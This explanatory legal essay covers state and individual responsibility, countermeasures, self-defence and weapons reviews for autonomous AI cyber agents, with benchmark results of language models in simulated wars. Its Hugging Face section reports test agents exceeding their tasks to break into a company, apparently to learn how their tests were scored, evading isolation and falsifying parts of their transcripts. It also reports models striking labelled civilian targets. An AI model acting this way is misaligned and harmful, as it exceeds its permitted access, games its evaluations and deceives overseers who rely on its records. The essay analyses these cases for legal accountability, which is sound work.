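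Attribution alone does not prove that a state broke the law. *Two nodes of interaction* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) discusses a hypothetical case in which a state's defensive AI interferes with another state's sovereignty without its operators' knowledge. The Commission's articles contain no general requirement of intent, so whether the state broke the law depends on the obligation concerned. Haataja finds no such requirement in the rule on sovereignty. On distinction, Abhimanyu George Jain writes in the same volume that reckless and negligent attacks on civilians violate the law, but reasonable mistakes do not.

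### When a person is criminally liable

An officer who deliberately uses an agent to destroy a civilian hospital's computers during a war commits a war crime. Convicting anyone is much harder if nobody wanted that result. The Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court (ICC), normally requires intent and knowledge. A person who did not aim at a consequence must at least have known that it would occur "in the ordinary course of events", which the ICC interprets as virtual certainty.

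A low error rate can become a virtual certainty at scale. Suppose a commander knows that an agent wrongly attacks 2 percent of the civilian machines it examines, and that its errors are independent. If it examines ten civilian machines, the chance of at least one wrongful attack is about 18 percent:

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18 percent

With 9,800 civilian machines, the chance that the agent will hit some of them is practically 100 percent. The commander knows this, though not which machines it will hit. A court might still doubt that this meets the Statute's wording of "intentionally directing attacks" at civilians.

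George Jain notes that courts routinely use the circumstances to infer what defendants knew. In the most flagrant cases, judges could conclude that a commander must have known that the agent would attack civilians, and therefore intended the attack. Prosecutors also have to identify the commander beyond reasonable doubt, and evidence that implicates a military unit may not show which officer gave the order. But George Jain is concerned that international tribunals have sometimes relied heavily on a defendant's membership of an organisation.

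### What a commander should have known

Command responsibility is another basis for conviction. A commander who had effective control over subordinates is liable for failing to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish their crimes, if the commander knew about them or meets a lower standard of knowledge. *Control in International Law* (Rikhof and Cocan, 2019) discusses control as a concept in many branches of international law. In command responsibility, it means the material ability to prevent or punish crimes, so it differs from the control over an operation that the ICJ required in *Nicaragua*.

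The lower standard depends on the court. The Yugoslavia tribunal's statute covered a commander who "had reason to know". The trial judges in *Blaškić* interpreted this as "should have known", but the appeals chamber rejected their reading in 2004 and required that information giving notice of the crimes was actually available to the commander. Article 28 of the Rome Statute deliberately goes further and covers a military commander who "should have known" in the circumstances.

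If a test report shows that an agent often mistakes clinics for barracks, a commander who has the report has reason to know that the agent may attack a clinic. If the commander has no report because they never asked for tests, a court could acquit under *Blaškić* but convict under Article 28.

Malik and colleagues argue that knowing what a system could do does not satisfy *Blaškić*, and that an agent may act too fast to produce any warning. A general awareness that AI makes mistakes does seem insufficient. But the Yugoslavia tribunal accepted fairly general warnings. In *Čelebići*, it gave the example of a commander who learns that certain soldiers are violent or were drinking before a mission. A report that a particular agent attacks clinics is at least as specific as the warnings in that example.

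Article 28 does not require commanders to foresee everything. Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias, also in the volume edited by Liivoja and Väljataga, write that a lack of technical expertise does not excuse commanders. They must learn the agent's limits and question what it reports. But a reasonable commander may be unable to predict how a learning agent will react to an unfamiliar network. The prosecution may then do better to argue that a reasonable commander would not have sent the agent there.

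### Proposals to close the gap

Command responsibility normally concerns crimes by human subordinates, and software cannot form criminal intent. Buchan and Tsagourias would still treat the agent as a subordinate and count its attack on a civilian network as a crime for this purpose, whatever its mental state, because they argue that the commander is punished for a personal failure, not for the agent's guilt. The commander would have to test the agent before use, and correct or withdraw it if it attacked civilians. If the agent were out of reach in an enemy network, the commander might have to warn the enemy. An officer who later took over the command would also have to deal with the agent's past crimes.

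This goes well beyond the usual meaning of Article 28, and the Rome Statute requires judges to interpret definitions of crimes strictly. Buchan and Tsagourias also exclude a "rogue" agent that pursues a goal outside the commander's orders, because the commander no longer controls it. This exception would favour officers who use the least controllable agents, unless launching such an agent counts as the commander's failure.

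States could instead make recklessness sufficient for war crimes. In *Galić*, the Yugoslavia tribunal accepted recklessness for attacks on civilians, but the Rome Statute's general rule on intent does not include it. A national law that included it would cover a commander who knew of a serious risk and took it anyway.

Other proposals rely less on individual guilt. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", which would make states answer for serious harm from autonomous weapons even when no person is guilty of a crime. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, wants a treaty that would also make the weapons' manufacturers liable. He describes a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Ukraine in July 2026 while flying without a link to an operator. Its operators had chosen the type of target, by programming it to destroy fuel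 tanks, but had not chosen the people it killed.

George Jain thinks state responsibility is often fairer and easier to establish than individual responsibility, because many violations result from poor training or faulty procedures rather than one person's wrongdoing. He cites NATO's 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which happened after American planners misidentified the building. A committee advising the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor did not think the pilots or senior commanders should face charges. The United States later paid China $28 million for the damage. But few victims can count on such compensation, because the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction.

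### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being told to. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion carried out from start to finish by an autonomous agent system. The company had a log of more than 17,000 events and used its own AI agents to separate real damage from decoys, but it still could not tell which model was behind the attack.

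The agents belonged to OpenAI. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI discovered its role in the attack when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials. Hugging Face had already revoked them because the attackers had used them. The two companies identified the source only when they compared the victim's evidence with the operator's records.

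OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking abilities with some safeguards switched off. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, sent a small team to investigate. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, mainly, it seems, to find out how their tests were scored. Agents joined even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. One agent acted as a coordinator and, while active, gave out about a tenth of all assignments. OpenAI calls the agents' actions an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the tests.

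METR had only six days at OpenAI's offices and relied heavily on AI to read the records. It found that the agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. An operator's records can therefore identify whose agents acted but be wrong about some of what they did.

No state had ordered the attack, so it was not attributable to the United States under Article 8. There was also no armed conflict, so no one could have committed a war crime. Responsibility was therefore a matter for the ordinary criminal and civil law of the countries concerned.

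### If a military unit had run the agents

If a cyber unit in state A's army had run the same tests, and the agents had broken into a company's servers in state B, the army would have had little reason to contact the company. B might have established that AI agents had carried out the break-in but never learned whose they were, and without that evidence it could not have made a legal case against A.

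If B obtained the evidence, attribution would be simple. The unit is an organ of A, and its official work included running the agents, so the agents' conduct would be attributable to A under Articles 4 and 7 even though they evaded the unit's controls. Whether A breached an obligation is less certain. The agents gained access to data and credentials and forced the company to rebuild some of its machines. States disagree about when such effects violate sovereignty, and some deny that sovereignty is a separate rule.

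The unit's commander would still not be guilty of a war crime in peacetime. Even during a war, stealing data and credentials is not an "attack" under most definitions, so the commander could not be liable for an unlawful attack. If the agents had instead wiped a civilian hospital's computers during a war and patients had died, the prosecution could point to an earlier warning. In early July, days before the attack on Hugging Face, agents compromised an internal OpenAI service and caused an outage. OpenAI responded by deleting the agents' messages and fixing the flaw.

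A commander with a similar report would have known that the agents could evade their limits, but not necessarily that they would attack civilians. Under *Blaškić*, the defence could argue that the report was not notice of a crime. Under Article 28, the prosecution could reply that a reasonable commander would have stopped the tests until engineers knew what else the agents might do. The defence might also call the agents "rogue" and therefore outside the commander's control. That argument should fail if the commander knew the agents had escaped before and could still have switched them off.

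## When an agent may strike back

A state that finds another state's agent in its networks can always protest. It can also take unfriendly but lawful steps, which lawyers call retorsion, such as expelling diplomats. But breaking into a foreign server and shutting it down is normally unlawful, so a state needs a legal ground to do it.

Outside armed conflict, a state has three main grounds for striking back. It may take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts, short of force, meant to make another state stop breaking the law or repair the injury. The plea of necessity excuses an act that is a state's only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. Self-defence allows a state to use force against an armed attack. During an armed conflict, the parties may attack each other's military objectives as part of ordinary hostilities. In rare cases they may also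 carry out belligerent reprisals, which are breaches of the law of armed conflict intended to make the enemy obey that law again.

| Ground | Need to identify the attacker | Notice | Permitted targets | Limit on the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countermeasure | Yes, and the attack must be attributable to a state | Normally required, with an exception for urgent cases | The responsible state, including private systems there | The injury suffered |
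| Necessity | No | No fixed requirement | Systems in any state | No serious harm to another state's essential interests |
| Self-defence | Yes, though states disagree about attackers who act for no state | Report to the UN Security Council afterwards | The attacker's military objectives | What is needed to end the attack |
| Ordinary hostilities | No, but the attacker must verify each target | Warning to civilians where circumstances permit | The enemy's military objectives and fighters | Civilian harm compared with military advantage |
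| Belligerent reprisal | Yes, as the enemy that broke the law | Warning beforehand | Almost only the enemy's armed forces | The enemy's violation |

### Countermeasures

Most hostile cyber operations are too minor to justify self-defence, so the most likely legal ground for striking back is countermeasures. These are allowed only in response to a state's breach of international law. Ordinary criminals cannot trigger them, and spying often does not either, because most states do not regard espionage as unlawful in itself. An agent that catches a foreign agent copying a ministry's files may therefore have no grounds for countermeasures.

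A countermeasure may not be punitive. It must end once the other state complies, and its effects should be reversible as far as possible. Margulies thinks the effects of flooding a network with traffic are usually reversible because the network recovers when the flood stops. But a flood can last for months, and even a short one can do permanent harm, for example if investors cannot sell their shares during a crash.

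The response can differ in kind from the breach and need not target the machines that carried it out. A state could answer a cyber operation by withholding a payment it owes, or by disrupting a company that had nothing to do with the operation. The response must not violate fundamental human rights or the humanitarian rules that protect people in war. Most lawyers also exclude any use of force, although a minority of the Tallinn experts would allow limited force in reply to force that falls short of an armed attack.

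Before acting, the injured state should call on the other state to stop, announce the countermeasure and offer to negotiate. Applied strictly, this would rule out automatic responses. But the International Law Commission accepts "urgent countermeasures" without notice, and France, the Netherlands, the United States and the United Kingdom reject a duty to give notice when doing so would spoil the response or expose a secret capability. A state that lets an agent respond at once must therefore be able to explain why it could not wait. That will be difficult if the agent could have isolated the affected computers first.

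It is unclear whether an ally's agent may take countermeasures on the victim's behalf. Margulies treats collective countermeasures as unavailable, and Schmitt took the same view in 2014. In *Collective Cyber Countermeasures?* (Schmitt and Watts, 2021), Schmitt says he has changed his position because of the evolving threat and discussions with government policymakers. For now, allies that share a defensive agent should not assume that it may strike back for all of them.

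### Necessity and self-defence

A state can plead necessity without knowing who attacked it, and even against a state that has done nothing wrong. But the response must be the only way to avert the peril, and it may not seriously impair an essential interest of any state it affects. The peril must also threaten an essential interest, such as keeping hospitals supplied, so a threat to a power station does not automatically qualify. Necessity does not permit the use of force.

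Self-defence requires an armed attack, which most states define by its "scale and effects". An operation that kills many people or causes major destruction qualifies. France would include one that paralyses large parts of the country, while the United States thinks any unlawful use of force can be enough. Stroppa notes in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and unilateral measures of self-help against malicious cyber operations* that no state or international organisation had yet publicly classified a cyber operation as an armed attack.

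An agent cannot settle this classification from network data alone. Germany calls it "a political decision taken in the framework of international law", as the Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force* notes. Officials would have to decide in advance which effects to treat as an armed attack, and many governments would rather not commit themselves.

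Force must also be necessary, which means that nothing milder would work. Suppose an agent finds a hidden back door into the power grid at a time of tension with the state that planted it. Several states accept self-defence against an imminent attack, but if the agent can delete the back door, force is unnecessary.

States disagree about whether self-defence is allowed against armed attacks by groups that act for no state. Stroppa lists Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and the United States as accepting it, while the International Court of Justice has twice taken a narrower view. Governments that accept it generally require that the state where the group operates be unable or unwilling to stop the attack. An agent that sees only hostile traffic cannot tell whether a foreign government is unwilling to stop it.

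### Hostilities and reprisals

Once an armed conflict exists, an agent does not need a new provocation for each strike. It may disable an enemy logistics server that has never sent a hostile packet, if the agent's operators comply with distinction, proportionality and precaution. But tracing malware to a server does not by itself make that server a lawful target.

Additional Protocol I bans belligerent reprisals against civilians, civilian objects, medical units, cultural property, the natural environment and objects that civilians need to survive. This ban does not bind every state in full. The United States has not joined the Protocol and does not accept the whole ban as customary law. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol, it reserved a right to take reprisals for serious and deliberate attacks on its civilians, after a warning and a decision at the highest level of government.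 The 1949 Geneva Conventions bar every state from reprisals against prisoners of war and the medical units of enemy armed forces.

The law still permits reprisals mainly against enemy forces, and only as a last resort. If an enemy wipes a hospital's servers, wiping an enemy hospital's servers in return is also a violation. A commander should never let an agent decide whether to carry out a reprisal.

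### Three kinds of proportionality

Self-defence allows only the force needed to end the armed attack, which can be more or less than the victim suffered. In wartime targeting, what the victim has suffered plays no part in weighing civilian harm against military advantage.

A countermeasure must be "commensurate with the injury suffered", taking into account the gravity of the breach and the rights involved. It can therefore be unlawful even if nothing smaller would make the other state comply. In 1978 the United States threatened to stop Air France's flights from Paris to Los Angeles after France refused to let an American airline switch to a smaller plane in London on its route to Paris. A tribunal found that the threatened ban was not "clearly disproportionate", since both measures concerned air travel between the two countries. Czechoslovakia diverted the Danube after Hungary abandoned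 a joint dam project, and in 1997 the International Court of Justice ruled the diversion unlawful. It had deprived Hungary of its fair share of the river, which mattered far more than the money Czechoslovakia stood to lose.

A response can pass one test and fail another. Suppose state B's malware has burnt out generators at state A's naval base, killing several sailors, and now threatens two more generators, both unmanned. A's agent can stop the malware only by cutting power to the military server that controls it. The same power line supplies a hospital whose backup generator is broken, and A's officers expect 30 patients to die if the power is cut.

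Cutting the power passes the self-defence test because nothing milder would end the attack, but it fails the targeting test because 30 civilian deaths are excessive compared with saving two generators. The response must pass both tests, so A may not cut the power. It would also fail as a countermeasure, however serious A's injury, because countermeasures may not involve force.

Disabling the server could also harm no civilians but be unnecessary for self-defence. This would be the case if the server had its own power supply, but the armed attack had ended a month earlier and no other was expected.

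### The captured hospital server

Suppose state A's agent is guarding a ministry's network in peacetime when an intruder starts wiping files. A's agent traces the traffic to a hospital server in state C. It does not know that state B's agent has taken over the server and is attacking through it.

A's agent blocks the hospital's server by cutting its connection to the ministry. The Australian Army Research Centre, which works through a similar case with a fictional agent called Chaos, considers this lawful because it affects only A's own network. A does not need to know who is responsible. If the hospital also sends the ministry disease reports, someone in A should arrange another way to receive them, but a mistaken block is easy to undo.

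*Tracing.* A's agent can study its own logs, and A's officials can ask the hospital for help, without any special legal ground. Breaking into the hospital's server to see who controls it is riskier. Few states would say that an intrusion violates sovereignty if it only collects information, but France and Iran suggest that any unauthorised intrusion does. If C agrees with them, A has broken the law just by entering the server. The intrusion could also crash a machine that doctors are using.

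Disabling the server would probably violate C's sovereignty, even if A meant no harm to C. If patients died, it could also be an unlawful use of force. A cannot call it a countermeasure against C, because C has done nothing wrong. If C knew about the misuse and failed to stop it, A could argue that C had breached a duty, but states disagree about whether that duty is binding. Calling it a countermeasure against B would excuse only what A does to B. A cannot claim self-defence either, because on most views wiping a ministry's files is not an armed attack.

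Necessity does not require C to be at fault, but it would not justify disabling the server. A has already blocked the traffic, so disabling the server is not the only way to protect the ministry, and doing so would threaten an essential interest of C, keeping patients alive. A's agent should therefore leave the server alone while A's officials ask the hospital or C's government to disconnect it. A war between A and B would not change this, since the hospital would still have special protection and C would be neutral.

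*Striking B's own network.* Suppose technicians in C examine the server, and A uses their findings and its own intelligence to trace the intrusion to a unit of B's army. Wiping a ministry's records interferes with A's government, so it probably violates A's sovereignty, and A may take a countermeasure against B. Unless the matter is urgent, A should first demand that B stop. A's agent could then encrypt the unit's command server, keep the key, and restore the files once B stops and repairs the damage. It could not shut down B's entire tax system over one ministry's files.

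### When the trace is wrong

Now suppose the evidence against B is false because a criminal group copied the army unit's tools. B had done nothing to A, so encrypting B's server violated its sovereignty and was not a countermeasure. B can demand reparation and may take countermeasures of its own.

A's good faith probably makes no difference. The International Law Commission holds that a state taking countermeasures acts at its own risk, and most of the Tallinn experts agreed, partly to discourage the spread of countermeasures. Some would have excused an honest and reasonable mistake. The experts accepted that a state acting in self-defence may be reasonably mistaken about the need for force, because failing to answer an armed attack may do it serious harm. A 2003 judgment of the International Court of Justice seems to contradict that view. In wartime targeting, a reasonable mistake is not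 a violation.

The strict rule for countermeasures seems right for agents. If reasonable mistakes were an excuse, an innocent state would have to bear the cost of another state's decision to automate. Those mistakes would also add up. If an agent attributes operations correctly 95 percent of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 countermeasures hits the wrong state is:

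1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 percent

Stroppa concludes that autonomous agents cannot yet meet the conditions for countermeasures, necessity or self-defence, and that states should cautiously limit them to retorsion. One of Stroppa's reasons, that programmers cannot encode qualitative judgement, is less convincing now that agents built on language models can read intelligence reports and weigh conflicting evidence. The remaining objection is that the decisive facts may be somewhere the agent cannot look, such as C's hospital, and that a government has to accept the legal and political risk of accusing another state.

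The Australian Army Research Centre argues that a planned offensive operation can be easier to keep lawful than an automatic defensive one, because its planners know the target and the expected effects beforehand. An agent that strikes back has to work out, while the attack continues, who attacked, which legal ground applies and how large a response that ground permits.

### Margulies's case for leeway

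Margulies worries that such strict rules reward whoever attacks first. A state cannot control the effects of a cyber operation exactly. If the law required the response to match the injury perfectly, a law-abiding victim would have to aim well below that level to be safe, and its response might be too weak to make the attacker stop. Margulies therefore proposes a "margin of appreciation", meaning some deference to the victim state's judgement about how strongly to respond.

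The victim state would earn this leeway by taking precautions in advance, such as mapping its rivals' networks and using several methods to check an agent's decisions. If the response then caused somewhat more harm than the original operation, the precautions would be evidence that the state had acted with due care. If the state had used an agent without being reasonably confident of the agent's precision, others could infer that it had violated proportionality. Margulies thinks existing law already allows precautions to be used as evidence in this way, but accepts that a separate duty to take them in peacetime is still emerging.

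Preparation would also save time. If an enemy launches an all-out attack on the power grid, there may be no time to find out whether the firewalls are holding. Margulies would let a state test its passive defences and milder responses beforehand, and rely on those tests when its agent responds with force. He would not let the state rely on earlier tests if officials found suspicious emails at a power plant before anyone opened them, because they would have time to warn staff and search the network.

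The leeway has limits. In another of Margulies's examples, Ruritania damages machinery in a single defence plant in Arcadia. Arcadia could attack several Ruritanian defence plants in self-defence or briefly cut power to Ruritania's armed forces, but it could not destroy the whole power grid. If Ruritania carried out a series of small, related attacks, Arcadia could respond to their combined effect and go beyond it by a reasonable amount.

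Margulies relies on the 1978 airline decision, in which the tribunal wrote that judging the proportionality of countermeasures "can at best be accomplished by approximation". This supports tolerating honest errors of measurement, but gives much less support to deliberately increasing the response, since the tribunal was comparing a change of aircraft with a halt to flights and did not entitle the victim to anything extra.

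In the volume edited by Liivoja and Väljataga, Margulies finds similar deference in wartime, because the Rome Statute makes it a crime to cause "clearly excessive" civilian harm, while Additional Protocol I prohibits "excessive" harm. But the higher threshold applies only to commanders' criminal liability, so their state still breaks the Protocol if the harm is excessive.

Leeway about the size of a response also does not excuse a state that hits the wrong country. Mapping a network and testing carefully make a false attribution less likely, but they give an innocent state no reason to tolerate an attack.

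### Two agents that answer each other

Leeway becomes dangerous when both sides automate their responses. Suppose each programs its agent to answer with 20 percent more disruption than it suffered, and the agents exchange one response every ten seconds. An officer who needs two minutes to understand what is happening would see the result of 12 responses:

1.2¹² ≈ 8.9

By then, the latest response is almost nine times as disruptive as the original operation, although each agent has added only a modest margin. These numbers are illustrative, and real agents might run out of targets or fail to break in. Without the margin, the exchange would not grow in this way, but it might still continue.

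Legally, the exchange should end after the first lawful countermeasure, because a state has no right to retaliate against one. But State B's agent cannot see State A's evidence or precautions, so when it detects an intrusion from A, it responds. If A had attributed the original operation to the wrong state, B would be right to treat A's response as unlawful.

There is no public record of two states' agents escalating in this way. Stroppa and the Australian Army Research Centre warn of escalation but offer no data, so the evidence has to come from automatic systems in other fields. In 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs drove the price of a biology textbook on Amazon above $23 million. One program set its price just below its competitor's, while the other set its own about 27 percent above the first one's. Each rule made some commercial sense alone, but together they pushed the price up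 for days before anyone intervened.

Automated trading also contributed to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when a leading index of US shares fell by about 9 percent during the day, much of it within minutes. Prices began to recover after an exchange automatically paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds.

These cases show that automatic systems can drive each other to results nobody wanted before a person steps in. We can't tell from them how often military agents would do so, since armed forces have stronger reasons than booksellers to build in limits. But nobody can pause the agents of two hostile states all at once, as an exchange can with its traders. Identifying an attacker is also harder than reading a price. Hugging Face could not tell whose agents had broken into its systems in July 2026, even with a detailed log, so an automatic counterattack would have relied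 on a guess about who was responsible.

Leeway is therefore easier to defend for a single response that a person has approved than for an agent that keeps responding by itself. A state that authorises an automatic response could limit the agent to one reversible action against a verified target. The agent would then have to wait for a person before acting again, whatever the other side did.

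## Reviewing and testing an agent before use

A state that orders its agent to strike back once and then wait needs to know before launch that the agent will obey. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I already requires a legal check at that stage, known as a weapons review. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

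Each state reviews its own weapons and does not have to publish the result. The duty to review binds the parties to the Protocol, but lawyers disagree about whether customary law extends it to other states. The ICRC argues that those states must do a similar review anyway, because every state must ensure respect for the law of armed conflict. The United States, which has not joined the Protocol, reviews new weapons under its own defence policy.

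Reviewers consider a weapon's normal or expected use and do not have to foresee every misuse. If that use would always be unlawful, the state may not use the weapon. If it would be unlawful only in some settings, the state has to restrict its use, for example by allowing an agent only in closed military networks.

### When an agent counts as a weapon

For an Article 36 review, an agent is a weapon if its makers or users intend it to carry out attacks, so the disagreement about what counts as an attack also affects which agents states review. Costa Rica treats ransomware as an attack and would have to review an agent that only encrypts files. Denmark might not have to, because it requires death, injury or physical damage. But Article 36 also covers "means" and "methods" of warfare, so an agent that only finds targets for other weapons may need a review too.

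A commercial language model that office workers use to write letters becomes part of a weapon when a military unit connects it to hacking tools and orders it to disable enemy servers. Reviewers therefore have to examine the assembled system, including the model's tools, instructions and limits. A state that buys the agent from an ally must still review it, since Article 36 covers weapons that a state acquires as well as those it develops.

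Few states have said publicly that they review cyber capabilities. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) reports that no state has publicly reviewed an AI cyber weapon, though secret reviews may exist.

### Tattersall and Copeland's nine steps

Alec Tattersall and Damian Copeland, in the volume edited by Liivoja and Väljataga, adapt the ICRC's guide on weapons reviews to autonomous cyber capabilities. Their method has nine steps. Reviewers first examine what the agent's code or algorithm does, how predictable and reliable the agent is, how far it can adapt, what safeguards it has, and how it interacts with networks and operators. They then determine its normal or expected use and decide whether it is a new weapon, means or method of warfare.

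Reviewers next check whether any rule specifically bans or restricts this kind of weapon, and then apply the general bans on weapons that are indiscriminate or cause unnecessary suffering. If no existing rule covers the expected use, they turn to the Martens Clause, which protects people in such cases through the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. They also consider other international law, such as neutrality and human rights, and domestic law. Finally, they give their legal advice.

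Suppose an army wants an agent that disables logistics servers. No treaty specifically bans cyber agents, and deleting logistics software does not cause soldiers unnecessary suffering. Approval therefore depends mainly on whether the army can direct the agent at military objectives and limit its effects. If the agent works reliably in a closed network but often mistakes civilian servers for military ones in a shared cloud, the reviewers could approve it only for the closed network. They would also have to ask whether it might pass through servers in neutral states.

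Nayak and colleagues want each review panel to include an independent expert on AI governance and a specialist in the law of armed conflict, and to deposit its findings with the ICRC within 90 days of the agent being ready for use. Outside technical expertise would help, because a military lawyer may not be able to judge whether a learning system's test results are meaningful. But states are unlikely to hand over detailed findings, since a description of an agent's weaknesses would help an enemy defeat it.

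Conroy (2024), in *Spotlight Panel on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, told a Red Cross conference that strengthening weapons reviews would be among the easiest ways to improve compliance. That is true of the legal procedure, but the tests reviewers need are much harder to get right.

### Why one review is not enough

An agent may change after it passes its review, whereas a missile stays much the same. Developers may change the agent's code, a supplier may replace its model, or the agent may learn from the networks it enters. States must review a weapon again if they modify it in a way that alters its function, but they may not know that a learning system's function has changed until they test it.

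Even a long series of successful tests proves less than it seems to. Suppose, for illustration, that testers show an agent 1,000 civilian machines and it attacks none of them. Its true error rate, *p*, could still be above zero. To find the highest rate that is reasonably consistent with this result, statisticians look for the rate at which 1,000 correct decisions in a row would happen only 5 percent of the time:

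(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 / 1,000 = 0.3 percent

In a network with 9,800 civilian machines, an error rate of 0.3 percent would mean about 29 wrongful attacks. To lower that estimate to one, the testers would need about 29,400 consecutive correct decisions. This calculation assumes that the test machines resemble the ones the agent will encounter in war.

After an update, earlier test results should no longer count unless the developers can show that the change does not affect how the agent chooses targets. An army that updates its agent every two weeks can't assemble a panel of lawyers each time, but it could rerun a large set of automated tests and send the agent back to the lawyers if its behaviour changed.

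An army could freeze an agent so that it cannot learn after launch, and have its approval lapse if anyone changes the model or its tools. This makes the review much more reliable, but a frozen agent may soon be useless against a defender who keeps fixing flaws in its software. Ideally, the developers would update what the agent knows about flaws without changing how it chooses targets. That is difficult with a language model, because both depend on the same network of learned connections.

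### From approving operations to approving systems

Writing for the Lieber Institute in January 2026, Jeff Biller predicted that legal checks would move from single operations to design, training and testing. If so, armed forces will depend much more on such tests. Biller expected developers to train systems in the law and in their own forces' rules of engagement, and testers to try to make the systems fail. Biller also predicted that accountability would shift from individual operators to commanders and designers.

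Approving a whole category of agents works for questions that have the same answer every time, such as whether an agent may copy itself outside a closed network. It cannot settle whether disabling a particular server would cause excessive civilian harm, because that depends on who is using the server that day. The duties in Article 57 still apply to every attack, so either a person must judge the targets before launch, or the tests must show that the agent can judge them itself.

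### What language models chose in simulated wars

Researchers have begun to test whether language models follow the law of armed conflict on simulated battlefields. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports 90 simulations of an air war, 30 with each of three models. In each simulation, one model played all six fictional states. On each of 14 days, every state chose up to three actions from a list of 30, which included peace talks and sanctions. Half the actions were strikes, with five each on military targets, dual-use targets such as ports and power facilities, and civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps.

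| Model | Simulations with a strike on a civilian target | Civilian targets struck per simulation | Dual-use targets struck per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | Two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | One-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

The civilian strikes are the clearest violations. The list of actions described these targets as civilian, so when the models chose to bomb a hospital, they had not mistaken it for a barracks. These strikes were still a small share of the models' decisions, since six states could take up to 252 actions in one simulation. The dual-use strikes may have been lawful, depending on the harm to civilians.

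The models also struck civilian targets more often as the war went on. The daily share of simulations with such a strike averaged about 2.5 percent over the first four days and about 25 percent over the last five. If agents in real networks behaved similarly, an hour-long test would reveal little about how an agent would behave over two weeks.

Drinkall acknowledges that offering so many strikes may have encouraged aggression, and that the study has no human players for comparison. The instructions also did not mention the law of armed conflict, so the results show what these models did when nobody told them to obey it. They might have done better with clear rules. The ranking of the models is also uncertain because, for the number of civilian strikes, only the difference between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 was statistically significant.

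*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names of countries and places removed. The models had to write a plan instead of picking from a list, and the published sample prompt includes an explicit request to address the law. A model's compliance score is the share of the scenarios' legal tests that its plans passed.

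| Model | Requests it refused | Legal limits it recognised | Compliance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.1% | 90.4% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 18.4% | 84.1% | 88.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.3% | 82.5% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.4% | 78.3% | 82.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2.9% | 75.4% | 79.0% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 5.1% | 70.1% | 75.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.7% | 30.2% | 38.5% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 1.5% | 28.7% | 35.0% |
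| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.5% | 25.4% | 31.0% |

Even the best model broke a rule about once in every twelve times that one applied. Disproportionate force made up 38 percent of violations, and attacks on protected sites made up 27 percent. Models that recognised more of the legal limits also complied with more of them, so Li and colleagues conclude that most violations came from failing to notice a limit rather than from ignoring it.

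The three small models at the bottom of the table matter most for agents that have to work inside an isolated network. Such an agent can't send questions to a large model in an outside data centre, so it may have to run on whatever hardware it finds inside the network. Engineers can make a model smaller still by storing its numbers less precisely, but when Li and colleagues compressed Llama-3.2-3B this way, its compliance fell from 31.0 to 7.5 percent. Asking models to reason before answering raised compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points among the five models that could do so.

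A plan can also cite the law and still endanger civilians. In one scenario, rebels hold a building beside a crowded maternity hospital. DeepSeek-V3.2 forbade its tanks from firing explosive shells at the building because it might collapse onto the hospital. But it also told snipers to shoot the fuel cans on rebel vehicles. Li and colleagues read this order as including vehicles parked in the courtyard next to the hospital. A reviewer who checked only whether the plan mentioned proportionality would have approved it.

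Li and colleagues used three language models as judges, gave them checklists written by military lawyers, and decided legal questions by majority vote. All three judges were also among the models being tested. In a trial on 27 scenarios, each judge alone disagreed with the human experts in about 7 to 15 percent of cases. A majority vote should be more accurate, but the 3.5-point gap between the top two models is still too small to mean much. Judging errors of this size cannot explain the much wider gap between the large and small models.

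Developers have since released newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos 5.2. These may score higher or lower than the earlier models did, so a state that wants to use one has to test it.

### From battlefields to networks

Neither benchmark includes a cyber operation, and there seems to be no public test of whether agents respect distinction and proportionality inside a computer network. Public cyber tests mostly measure whether a model can break into a system.

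Some of the battlefield results probably carry over to cyber operations. A model that bombs a labelled hospital unprompted should not choose targets in a network, and a model that overlooks legal limits in a written briefing will probably overlook them in a server's logs. Good results carry over much less. The scenarios gave the hospital's location, but an agent in a network has to find it. The models also only had to name actions or write plans, while an agent carries out thousands of small steps, any of which might crash a machine that civilians need.

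Li and colleagues tested how models plan when reports conflict, a common problem in networks. When they replaced 40 percent of the intelligence in a scenario with conflicting reports, the tactical quality of Claude Opus 4.6's plans fell from 0.84 to 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models tended to pick one version of events and ignore the other. This result concerns tactics, not legal compliance, but planted files would easily mislead an agent that handles evidence this way.

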